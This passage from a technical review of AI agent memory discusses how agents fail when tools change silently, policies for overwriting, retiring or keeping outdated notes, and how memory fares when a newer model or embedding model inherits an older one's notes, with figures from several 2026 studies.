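| Nothing | 46 | 4.0 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50 | 3.9 | – | – |
| "Read the documentation first", in the system prompt | 29 | 4.0 | – | – |
| "Read the documentation first", in the task message | 99 | 3.7 | 25 | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54 | 3.5 | – | – |
| The documentation itself, in the task message | 99 | 2.9 | – | – |
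| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79 | 4.6 | – | – |
| "Read back the result and correct it" | 91 | 6.5 | 69 | 10.6 |

Telling the agents that the service had changed made almost no difference. The notice gave the date of the update and referred them to the documentation, but only 7% checked it before making their first change.

A standing instruction to read the documentation made things worse. Agents followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones, probably because the earlier search had put the old documentation into the conversation and they thought they knew what it contained. One agent wrote that it could search again, "but I already know the format from the previous search."

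The same instruction in the task message made every agent search, and almost all succeeded if the documentation had the answer. If it didn't, success rose by only two points. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction raised model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and input tokens by 40%, with no gain in success.

The instruction to read back the result was the only one that helped substantially in both settings. With complete documentation, it worked even when it was in the system prompt. An agent may act on its memory of the documentation, but that memory can't include what a service has just stored. Most agents still made the old mistake before fixing it.

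Xu and colleagues report that agents given the instruction needed more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience. That count includes the calls used to find and repair an error. They didn't test the instruction on agents whose experience was still valid, so we don't know how many calls it adds in that case. It probably adds fewer, since an agent that finds nothing wrong can stop after one extra check.

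A service can also return the stored record without the agent asking for it. This added no model calls when the agent's experience was still valid, but the service's developer has to add this feature. The agent also may not act on the record. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake and didn't try again.

### What a check has to look at

The services in these tests made checking unusually easy because they always showed a stored priority as a word, such as "Highest" or "Low". If a real service returned only the number 1, an agent that still treated 1 as the highest priority would not detect the error.

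A vague instruction to check results may not help agents notice tool failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made tools fail while agents were using them. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when nothing was wrong. Adding a line to the prompt that told agents to check each result didn't improve detection. Examining a plausible value more closely often doesn't show that it is wrong, whereas reading back a stored event gives the agent new information to compare with the request.

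The check also has to cover the thing that changed. A refund assistant that reads back only the amount would miss a change in the currency. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to code after documented changes in widely used software (Python, Node.js and SQLite). A check with typical inputs missed 41% of all possible wrong repairs in their main test. Adding one input chosen from the notes on what had changed cut this to 6.5%. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs, the improvement was smaller, with the

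share of wrong programs that passed falling from 71% to 48%. In the calendar and task tests, the change always affected something the user had asked for, so comparing the result with the request was enough.

Rejecting unknown fields would turn some silent changes into errors. Xu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested a similar check in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They renamed fields, altered descriptions and added distracting tools, then checked each call against the current definition. If a call was invalid, the model got a detailed error report and a chance to repair the call. A small Qwen model recovered from 19 of 22 failures on one benchmark and 33 of 45 on another, while simply trying again hardly helped. This check would catch "attendees" but not a reversed priority scale, because 1 is still an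 allowed value.

### Histories written by researchers

Many studies of memory give the agent a history that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues compared such histories with the agents' own on the same tasks. After a tool changed, agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time. Agents given a hand-written history, in which an agent made the correct call, read back the result and confirmed it, succeeded 88% of the time. When the hand-written history left out the reading-back step, they succeeded 58% of the time.

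When the history contained a check of the result, agents copied the check along with the call, and 84% read back their own result, compared with 30% when the history was their own earlier task. With valid experience, agents succeeded almost every time with either history. Outdated experience lowered success by 54 points with the agents' own history but by only 11 with the history that contained the check, so a study using only the latter would underestimate the loss.

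The same result suggests that, if agents copy whatever their history contains, a harness could help by adding a checking step to every procedure it saves. Xu and colleagues tried this only with a full conversation, so it might work less well with notes or skills.

Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, found no harm from memory that no longer fitted the task. Cao gave a small Qwen model a ready-made shopping procedure, which was to add up the cheapest item in each category. In one task, a discount made a different pair of items cheaper, and the model chose the right pair every time. None of its 24 answers with a procedure in memory showed the errors Cao was looking for. But two features of the test hide the problem. The model hadn't learned the procedure by using it, and the task message contained every price and rule it needed. Xu and colleagues' agents also did well when the task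 message contained the current documentation.

### How often real tools fail silently

Xu and colleagues deliberately made every change silent, so their failure rates apply only after a silent change has happened. For evidence on real interfaces, they cite *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which sent slightly wrong requests to commercial services from 27 companies. On one people-search service, a query for the job level "vp" found 28,417 people, while "vice_president" found none and produced no error.

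Of 61 wrong requests that broke a rule stated only in the documentation, 44 failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a rule software could check automatically. In a small extra test, four of five services ignored an unknown field, just as the calendar ignored "attendees". Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in public interface descriptions and found that about 85% had no rules that software could check.

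These numbers are limited evidence about tools that change, because the errors came from deliberate mistakes, not from updates to the services. The requests only looked up data, so the results don't show how services handle requests to create or change something. All the requests also went through one intermediary, Monid, which caught 110 of the 111 checkable errors before they reached the companies. Monid is affiliated with the authors.

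Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the history of 515 MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents, and found that 54.6% of the original tools had been modified or withdrawn by the latest version. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the public MCP registry, found that 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these servers had only rewritten their description, which may not affect how a tool works. The registry doesn't record tool definitions. Neither study measures how often a call that used to work starts to fail without an error, so the overall risk of experience rot is unknown.

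### Bigger models and messier jobs

All six models in the main experiment were small or mid-sized and ran in the same simple harness. MCPEvol-Bench shows that stronger models also have trouble when tools change. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. But those agents had never used the original tools, so the drop can't be due to outdated experience. Qwen3.8-Flash avoided nearly all the failures because it always read back its work, and a larger model that did the same might too.

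The tasks were also short, and each tool changed in only one way. A real update often changes several things at once, and one of them may produce an error that alerts the agent to the rest. But reading back the result of every step would be harder in a long job where the agent has dozens of changes to make. Most of the remedies were tested only with the earlier task still in the conversation. When the agent had a memory file instead, putting the current documentation beside the file cut the loss from outdated experience from 27 points to 10, while recording the service's version in the file cut it only to 20.

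## Environments that change version by version: overwrite, retire or keep old knowledge

In the calendar tests, the tool changed once, and after that the old way of using it was wrong. Other changes leave old knowledge partly valid. If the refund shop switches to a new payment provider, orders from before the switch may still have to go through the old one. An assistant that overwrites its note can't refund those orders, but if it keeps both notes, it may follow the wrong one. The evidence so far favours hiding outdated notes from the model while keeping them in storage. But much of it comes from simulations and small models, and little of it tests what happens when an old rule applies again.

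### One goal under five sets of rules

The broadest test of this kind comes from *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied experience rot). *EvoArena* turns each of 89 command-line jobs from the benchmark Terminal-Bench into a chain of four or five versions that keep the job's goal but change its rules.

In one chain, the agent sets up a server with a git repository, a store of files that records every change. When a user uploads a page called hello.html to the repository, the page has to appear on a website. The rules become stricter with each version:

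1. Any set-up that works is acceptable.
2. The repository must publish the page itself, using a script that runs after each upload.
3. The supplied script puts the page in one folder while the web server reads from another, so the agent has to make them match.
4. The website moves to a protected folder, and the script may write there only through membership of a particular user group.
5. Only uploads to the branch called "main" may go live, and the server must reject uploads to the old "master" branch. The permissions from version 4 still apply.

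An agent that copied the page into place by hand could pass version 1 but would fail version 2. By version 5, an agent has to drop the old branch but keep the permissions, so neither repeating the last solution nor starting from scratch is ideal.

EvoArena has two other parts. The first contains chains of 5 to 15 changes to open-source software. After each step, the test installs the developers' own solution, so the agent's mistakes don't carry forward, unlike in BOBA. The second has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users, whose tastes change over conversations that typically run to 175,000 tokens. For example, one user first wants a supermarket with a predictable layout and later asks how to cook with sumac and preserved lemons, and the agent has to work out where she would shop now.

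### Steps and chains

Step accuracy is the share of individual versions or questions that an agent gets right. Chain accuracy is the share of chains in which it gets every step right. If an agent passes 80% of steps and the results are independent, it will complete a five-step chain 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the time.

A model's results on the steps of a chain aren't independent. GPT-5.5 passed 62.8% of the command-line steps. If the results were independent, it would have completed about 10% of the five-step chains, but it completed 31.8%. Evidently some jobs were easy for it in every version and others were hard in every version. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed fewer steps (53.8%) but completed more chains (39.3%), so the two measures can rank models differently.

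For software, Xu and colleagues define "chain accuracy" differently, as the share of a chain that the agent completes before its first failure. The preference chains are also very short, with 505 questions across 313 chains. The three chain scores therefore aren't comparable.

Across eight models, average step accuracy was 43.6% on command-line jobs, 27.9% on software and 47.3% on preferences. Xu and colleagues present the mean of the three, 39.6%, as evidence that agents struggle when their environment changes.

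### Did change cause the low scores?

Much of the difficulty of EvoArena's tasks was already present in the original versions. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard* (2026) lists scores on the original command-line tasks of 73.2% for GPT-5.5 and 67.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness, Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 thus failed 27% of the originals and 37% of EvoArena's tasks, about a fifth of which are the originals. If it did equally well on those in both tests, it passed about 60% of the changed versions, 13 percentage points below its score on the originals. This gap is approximate because the two tests may have used different settings.

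The later versions do seem harder, and a longer list of requirements would explain the lower scores. The scores aren't evidence that the agents failed to adapt, because the agents in these runs had no memory. Each version came with full instructions and its own workspace, so an agent working on version 5 had never seen version 1 and couldn't be misled by it.

Faulty tasks may also explain some of the failures. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, and EvoArena may have inherited some of the faults if it started from the uncorrected versions, though Xu and colleagues checked that a reference solution passed every version of their tasks. Models have also improved since. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 87.6% on the corrected Terminal-Bench tasks using the Terminus 2 agent, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard* (2026).

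On the preference questions, GPT-5.5 was also better at following a change than at weighing preferences against each other. It did best on questions about how a taste had developed over time (50.9%), worse on those that depended on a single preference (41.9%), and much worse when two preferences conflicted (17.1%).

### A history of edits

Xu and colleagues also built EvoMem, which adds a log of edits to an agent's ordinary memory. When the agent revises a note, EvoMem saves a "patch" containing the old text, the new text, the reason for the change and the evidence for it. A note that only adds something new needs no patch. On later tasks, the agent reads its current notes along with a few relevant patches. For the web server, a patch might record that publishing moved from "master" to "main" when the rules changed.

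The table gives averages over the eight models, in percent.

| Part of EvoArena | Step accuracy | Step accuracy with EvoMem | Chain accuracy | Chain accuracy with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Software | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

Xu and colleagues report an average gain from EvoMem of 1.5 points per step and 3.7 per chain. Only the preference results show what the edit history itself adds, because the agents there had an ordinary memory in both conditions. The other two parts compared EvoMem with no memory, so ordinary notes might have helped as much. Some models did worse with EvoMem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each lost more than 2 points per step on software, and GLM-5.1 lost 2.9 on preferences.

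GPT-5.5 had the largest gain in chain accuracy, from 31.8% to 45.5% on command-line jobs. That is about twelve more complete chains, but the agent passed only about ten more tasks overall, so it must have fixed isolated failures in nearly complete chains and lost a few tasks elsewhere. The gain is useful if a company needs every version to work, though chance could account for part of it.

The main argument for keeping an edit history is that an old rule may still apply to an older release, or to the current one if someone reverses an update. Xu and colleagues call the loss of such rules "state collapse". But EvoArena only includes chains that go from older versions to newer ones, so it doesn't test the cases where the history should help most.

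### When everything stays

Keeping every note can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a simulation where a simple program, not a language model, chose a tool for each of 160 tasks. For a stretch of 40 tasks, the tool that used to work stopped working. During those tasks, a program with no memory succeeded 31% of the time, while one that kept every note succeeded 21% because it went on choosing the old tool.

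A memory that replaced old notes with new ones also scored 21%. It stored only successes, so it could replace an old note only after the program happened to succeed with a different tool, and the old note made that unlikely.

Old facts can also mislead a language model that has been given the current fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. For each of 468 questions, two memory systems returned the same statement first, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. One of the systems also returned older versions below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 68.4%.

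Showing the year of each statement removed nearly all of this damage. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with or without the old versions, and GLM-4.6 scored 95.7% with them and 97.2% without them. So a system can keep old facts if it also keeps reliable dates and shows them to the model.

An October 2026 test suggests that marking the order of statements may not always be enough to stop a model from using an obsolete one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When an obsolete version of the fact replaced one unrelated statement, Qwen2.5-7B got 33 right and Qwen3-14B got 65. Every wrong answer gave the obsolete value.

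The invented updates in this test often contradicted real knowledge. One statement correctly says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one replaces him with Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying more on what it learned in training than on the old note. Poikarayil and colleagues had also used these 74 questions to develop their prompt, and both models come from one family. Stronger models are probably less vulnerable, since GPT-6 Luna handled up to ten versions of a fact well in AgingBench.

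### When the new fact replaces the old

Overwriting works well when someone states the new value outright. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree to a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another, and the agent later has to issue the refund. Agents running GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on 75 to 100% of such tasks, depending on the field, when their fact store overwrote old values. They succeeded on 35 to 70% when they searched all the old records instead. Combining the two methods did worse than overwriting alone, with 50 to 80% success, apparently because the search brought back values that the fact store had already replaced.

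A system can overwrite a fact only if it recognises that two notes describe the same thing. In StaleBench, when every statement used full names, matching on those names made the top result current for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", this fell to 16.9%. A matcher that compared spellings more loosely reached 71.4%. A system told which statements belonged together still reached only 82.7%, because its search also worked less well with short names.

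A language model can make these decisions instead, but it may delete the wrong things. Murshed rebuilt a published method called ERASE, in which a model looks at the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. Qwen2.5-14B made 147 deletions, including facts about people or organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned. For 13.3% of the 150 facts tested, no version was left in the search results. The top result was current 95.3% of the time with GLM-4.6 and 85.3% with Qwen2.5-14B, so the danger depends heavily on the model.

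### Retiring a note without deleting it

A system can avoid losing a note permanently by marking it inactive instead of deleting it. TEPA, a method proposed by Zhou and colleagues, gives each note a key for its subject and a value for its claim. It then counts the later results that support the claim (s) and those that contradict it (f), and gives the note a score of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA retires a note if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if fewer than 34% of recent results support it, once there are at least three. The second rule matters after a sudden change, because a note with ten successes would otherwise need 25 failures before its score fell below 0.3, which is too many when each failure is a failed refund.

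In the simulation, TEPA succeeded 95% of the time after the old tool stopped working, failing only the first few tasks. It led the memory that kept everything by 74.0 points during that stretch, but by only 16.7 points over all four stretches. A 74.0-point lead in one stretch and ties in the other three would average 18.5 points, so TEPA must have done slightly worse in those three, by about 2.4 points on average. This is probably because the old tool eventually started working again, and TEPA had to relearn a rule that the other memory had never dropped.

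These results depend on clean keys and simple questions. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell from 95% to 78%. On a set of very long histories, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while keeping everything led to 35% correct answers. In a test with changing user preferences, TEPA did no better overall than using no memory.

Marking a note as outdated also does nothing unless the search uses the mark. Graphiti, one of the memory products in StaleBench, correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts, but its default search ignored the marks. The top result was current for only 34.7% of questions. When Murshed ranked the valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3%.

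An agent can also test a doubtful note before retiring it. In the GLOVE system (Yin and Du, 2026), an agent that gets an unexpected result repeats the same action several times and replaces the old record with what it observes. The number of repeats depends on how predictable the environment is. A tool that always responds the same way may need only one. For a tool with two possible outcomes, Yin and Du's formula gives 220 as a cautious upper limit on the repeats needed to be 95% sure of each outcome's probability to within 10 percentage points.

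Some actions can't be repeated as a test. For example, issuing a second refund would pay the customer twice. In such cases, GLOVE hides the old note and waits for similar situations to come up. GLOVE also depends on the agent getting an unexpected result, and an agent that stops checking its tools may never get one.

### Choosing a policy

The right policy depends on how the agent learns of the change and whether anyone may need the old rule again.

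| Kind of change | Policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A customer states a new address, and nobody needs the old one | Overwrite | Recognising that both notes concern the same fact; a wrong match destroys information |
| A method stops working, and the agent learns this only from results | Retire the note and keep it in an archive | Several failed or repeated attempts, and relearning if the method works again |
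| Old and new rules apply to different orders, releases or customers | Keep both, each labelled with its date and the cases it covers | More storage, longer prompts, and a risk of following the wrong rule |

If the record of past values matters, as in an audit, Murshed advises against overwriting even when the new value is certain. Saving storage is rarely a strong reason to overwrite. Keeping every version of the 468 facts in StaleBench took 995 entries, compared with 467 for the best overwriting systems.

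When the history is short, an agent can read all of it in order. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, this gave 95 to 100% success on updated facts. For the simplest customer-support tasks, it cost $0.00126 per session, compared with $0.00066 for the overwriting store and $0.00046 for no memory. At these prices, one wrong refund would cost more than thousands of sessions. But each history had only four to six sessions, and rereading everything costs more with each session added.

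The refund shop with two payment providers needs a note containing both rules: refunds for orders placed before the switch go through the old provider, and refunds for later orders go through the new one. The assistant can easily write this note if someone tells it about the switch. If it has to work this out from failed refunds, it will probably learn first that the old method stopped working, and only later which orders still need it.

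## A new model inherits the old model's memory

An agent's memory often outlasts the model that wrote it. Three Claude models ran the office shop in Project Vend, and by the end of November 2026 none of them was available on Anthropic's own platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the last of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was available for 14 months, and Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. A shop that collects refund notes for several years will pass them to several new models.

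People who switch assistants face a small version of the same problem. Google's Gemini lets them paste in a summary written by their old assistant or upload their full chat history as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini update makes it easy to import memories*. The quality of the summary depends on the old assistant, and the evidence so far suggests that what an old model leaves out causes more problems for new models than difficulty understanding what it wrote.

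### Separating the writer from the reader

The most direct test, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, September 2026), used two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each model served both as a writer, which turns a history into stored memory, and as a reader, which answers questions from that memory.

The test used 48 scripted histories with 160 questions each. Some questions were about a single fact, and others involved facts that had changed, contradictory reports, chains of several facts, or two names for the same thing. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training, and a program checked for an exact match.

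Goyal and Ray compared four formats:

- the full history, which the reader takes in whole
- chunks of the history, about 512 characters each, from which a search picks eight per question
- free-form notes, in which the writer condenses the history to at most 128 KiB, or about 130,000 characters
- fixed-schema records, in which the writer fills in slots such as "project A, deadline, (value)"

The first two formats keep the original text, so only notes and records depend on which model did the writing.

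A new model that scores badly with old notes may just be a weak reader. Goyal and Ray therefore compared each reader with itself:

retained performance = (score with inherited memory − chance) / (score with own memory − chance)

Chance accuracy is practically zero here, because nobody can guess a random code. Qwen answered 47.19% of questions correctly with its own notes and 33.91% with Llama's. The ratio of the second number to the first is 0.72, so Qwen kept 72% of its performance. A ratio above 1 means the inherited memory works better than the new model's own.

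### Two large shifts that cancel out

| Format | Reader | Correct with its own memory (%) | Correct with the other model's memory (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.62 | 47.53 | +9.91 |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.19 | 33.91 | −13.28 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.56 | 84.45 | −0.11 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.78 | 98.80 | +0.02 |

Llama gained almost 10 points by switching to Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost more than 13 points by switching to Llama's. With the full history, Llama scored 71% and Qwen 91%. With retrieved chunks, Llama scored 53% and Qwen 56%.

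Before collecting these results, Goyal and Ray recorded a prediction that inheriting notes would reduce retained performance by more than 5 points, averaged over the two directions. The estimated loss was −1.47 points, a slight gain, because Qwen lost about 28% of its performance and Llama gained about 26%. The average isn't exactly halfway between these figures because Goyal and Ray calculated the ratio separately for each history. They also predicted that performance would fall more with notes than with fixed-schema records, and this prediction failed for the same reason.

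Goyal and Ray conclude that an average can hide a serious failure, and that developers should test the direction they plan to take. That is good advice, but the failed prediction also shows that scores depended much more on which model wrote the notes than on whether the reader had written them itself. Both readers scored about 47% with Qwen's notes, but 38% and 34% with Llama's. Averaged over the two readers, scores were only 1.7 points higher with a model's own notes than with inherited ones. If each model had struggled with the other's way of writing, there should have been a loss in both directions.

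In the bank and AgingBench tests, too, notes seemed to be worse when the weaker model wrote or maintained them.

An ordinary upgrade probably goes in the harmful direction, because the stronger model inherits the weaker one's notes. The company would notice a drop of only 3.7 points, though, not the full 13, because Llama scored 37.62% with its own notes before the handover and Qwen scored 33.91% with the same notes afterwards. The other 9.6 points are the improvement over Llama's score that the company would have seen if Qwen had written the notes from the start.

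This test suited fixed-schema records unusually well, which weakens the case for them. Goyal and Ray took the schema from the event fields of the scripted histories, so every fact had a matching field. A customer's odd reason for returning a gift card might not fit any field. The readers also looked up records differently from notes, so the two differed in more than format.

### Left out or misread?

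When a new model gives a wrong answer from old notes, it may have misunderstood them, or the notes may never have contained the answer. To find out which, Goyal and Ray gave the readers progressively better evidence, much as Zhu and colleagues did in AgingBench. The table shows accuracy averaged over all writer-reader pairs for notes, and over both readers for chunks.

| What the reader received | Notes (%) | Chunks (%) |
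|---|---|---|
| The memory as usual | 41.6 | 55.0 |
| The exact stored items containing the answer | 45.2 | 91.4 |
| The original event | 91.9 | 91.9 |

With notes, perfect retrieval added only 3.6 points, while the original event added another 46.7. Those 46.7 points are 80% of the 58.4-point gap between the usual score and a perfect one. Goyal and Ray attribute them to the writing stage. With chunks, the search caused 81% of the gap and storage almost none of it. (The 80% is a share of all the errors made with notes, including errors that readers made with their own. It isn't a share of the 13 points that Qwen lost.)

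This method can count the new model's misunderstandings as the writer's errors. Suppose a note contains a project's deadline, but in wording that confuses the new model. The model will fail with the note and succeed with the original event, so the failure will be counted as the writer's error. The 80% therefore includes facts that the writer left out or garbled, and possibly facts that the new model misunderstood.

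Two other results suggest that missing facts are the main problem. In a preliminary test on 12 separate histories, Goyal and Ray measured how much of the necessary evidence remained in the notes. Qwen's notes contained 85.6% of it in about 143 KiB, while Llama's contained 64.5% in about 159 KiB.

They also had each reader rewrite the inherited notes in its own style, which should have helped if unfamiliar wording was the problem. Instead, accuracy fell by 1.2 points when Qwen rewrote Llama's notes and by 4.2 points when Llama rewrote Qwen's, although Llama's rewriting reached only 42% of the notes it was meant to cover. Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, a serious problem in a test that asks for exact codes.

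When a new model seems to misread the old model's notes, therefore, the notes are often missing the information it needed. If the old model never recorded the deadline for project A, the new model may answer with the deadline for project B, and an observer would think it had misread the notes.

Omission won't be the main cause of errors in every task. Questions about exact codes make it more likely to be, because the reader can't answer them if the writer left the code out, and they take little judgement to answer otherwise. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests harder decisions, such as what to do when a memory conflicts with other evidence. Across three memory systems, 61 to 62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

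### Do newer models have the same problem?

Goyal and Ray tested one pair of models, both old by the standards of 2026 and with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The two models are about the same size and come from different companies, so swapping one for the other wasn't a typical upgrade. The effect is much smaller in newer models paired with more careful memory systems.

*ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system that stores each fact with the context needed to understand it. It tried all 25 pairings of a writer, the model that writes the memory, and a reader, the model that answers questions from it, using five models from GPT-4.1 mini to Claude Opus 5.5. On 1,540 questions about long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, changing the writer moved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.1 points for changing the reader. Opus 5.5 scored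 93.57% with memory written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B and 93.96% with its own.

Here the reader mattered more than the writer, the reverse of what Goyal and Ray's test found. Better models probably leave out less. The system also gives the writer detailed instructions on what to keep and extracts facts from one session at a time, so even a modest model can write usable memories.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with notes that link every statement to the original conversation. Three models wrote notes on the LoCoMo conversations and four models read them, and every pairing scored between 90.1% and 93.3%. Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest when reading its own notes (91.17%, against 92.79% and 92.86% with the other two models' notes). The differences are small, but there is no sign that a model reads its own notes best.

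Other studies do show an advantage for a model's own notes. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, coding agents gained from memories that other models had written, but gained most from their own. *Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the largest effect. It paired seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in every combination of note writer and reader, and tested them on encyclopedia questions that require several facts. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes on one set of questions, and 25.9 points higher on another.

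The gap can't be due to some models writing better notes, because both averages counted every model equally as a writer and as a reader. However, the notes were unusual because the writer had seen the question and had to store evidence without stating the answer. The reader therefore had to finish the writer's reasoning, and a model may be better at finishing its own. Each set also had only 34 questions.

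Yang and colleagues then trained two small models to translate notes between writers and readers. This nearly eliminated the gap and raised the average score from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first set and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second. So misreading can be a problem, and rewriting can sometimes fix it, at least for short working notes on a single question. Their finding that rewording a memory often changed the answer is weaker evidence. Their filter accepted rewordings that kept as little as a quarter of the key terms, so some answers could have changed because information was missing.

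Having the right note doesn't guarantee success either. Tablan and colleagues tested two models with each other's notes on banking tasks that the receiving model had never solved alone but the other had solved while building its notes. In both directions, the receiving model passed about 31% of its attempts.

### A half-migrated search index

An agent that retrieves chunks of text from its memory usually depends on a second model, called an embedding model. This model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The agent searches its memory by comparing the question's vector with the stored ones. Two embedding models can give the same sentence quite different vectors, so after an upgrade to the embedding model, the old vectors may no longer match new questions.

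Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedding model, bge-large-en, from version 1.0 to 1.5. Both versions produce 1,024 numbers per text, so a database accepts a mixture of their outputs without raising an error.

| Search index | Correct answers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All old vectors | 42.57 | – |
| Half old, half new | 47.53 | 4.96 |
| All new vectors | 54.47 | 11.90 |

The half-migrated index gained 4.96 of a possible 11.90 points. Half of the possible gain is 5.95 points, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the unconverted half, and mixing the two versions lowered the gain by perhaps one more point. The two versions produce similar vectors, though, with an average similarity of 0.904, where 1 means identical, so a mixture of unrelated models could do far worse.

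Real upgrades can fail silently in the same way. Google's *Embeddings* guide warns that vectors from its current and previous models are incompatible, and tells customers to re-embed all their data. Both models produce vectors of 3,072 numbers by default, so checking the size would not reveal that old and new vectors had been mixed.

Re-embedding one agent's memory is cheap, at about 1.3 US cents per history in Goyal and Ray's test. Re-embedding a company's hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small adapter that translates each new question into the old model's vectors, so the old index can stay in use. The adapter recovered 95 to 99% of the search quality of a full re-embedding.

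Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that adapters should instead be compared with the old model, because an adapter is worth having only if it beats that model. In one of their upgrades, the old model placed 83.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten results and the new one placed 88.1%. An adapter therefore had to keep at least 94.7% of the new model's quality to match the old model. The best of the five kinds they tried kept 64%. Across all their tests, adapters beat the old model on only one pair, and by a negligible margin.

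Another shortcut did better. It uses the old index to find candidate documents for each question, and the new model converts and re-ranks only those. In the same upgrade, this method came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's quality after converting 26.4% of the documents. But a company that wants to switch off the old index still has to convert the remaining documents eventually.

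### Repairing inherited notes

If a new model does badly with old notes, it can try to rewrite them. Goyal and Ray counted a rewrite as successful if the new model reached 90% of the score it got with fresh memory of its own. They allowed three budgets for each attempt.

| Repair | Llama to Qwen: histories repaired (of 48) | Qwen to Llama: histories repaired (of 48) | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
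| Rewrite the notes without the raw history | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rebuild the notes from the raw history | 34 | 0 | $0.76 |
| Re-embed the chunks | 48 | 48 | $0.013 |
| Rebuild the fixed-schema records | 48 | 48 | About zero |

Neither model repaired any histories from the notes alone. This is consistent with the notes omitting necessary facts, because rewriting can't restore a missing fact. With the raw history, Qwen repaired 34 of 48. Llama repaired none because every attempt reached the output length limit before finishing, so a higher limit might have changed that result.

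Llama's failure to repair Qwen's notes is also odd because Llama already scored 26% higher with those notes than with its own. On average, the notes should have passed the 90% mark without any repair. The most likely explanation is that the repair damaged them, as Llama's rewriting had done in the test of style. A company should therefore test inherited notes before it lets a new model edit them. A quick check can be very rough, since scores on 20 of Goyal and Ray's questions differed from scores on the other 140 by about 10 points on average. Such a check might catch a collapse in performance, but it could easily miss a loss as large as Qwen's.

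An agent can also avoid the need for repair by consulting the original records when it answers. When Fu and colleagues let their agent use only its organised notes, and not the original conversations, accuracy fell from 88.96% to 80.32%. It fell less, to 86.04%, when the agent could use only the conversations.

Raw conversations contain customers' private details as well as the facts an agent needs, so keeping years of them is risky. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping an encrypted copy with limited access and a schedule for deleting it. After the deletion, a company can't recover details missing from the agent's notes, so it makes sense to rebuild the notes with the best available model before then.

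## Procedures handed to another model, task or job role

An inherited procedure can do more damage than an inherited note that lacks a fact. The missing fact usually only leaves the model unable to answer the question, but a procedure changes how the model works, and a routine that helps one model can keep another from using a better method of its own. In one test, spreadsheet skills that a small model wrote raised its own success rate by almost half and cut a stronger model's by nearly two-thirds. Losses that large are rare in the published tests, where most model-written skills also helped other models.

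### A small model's skills in other hands

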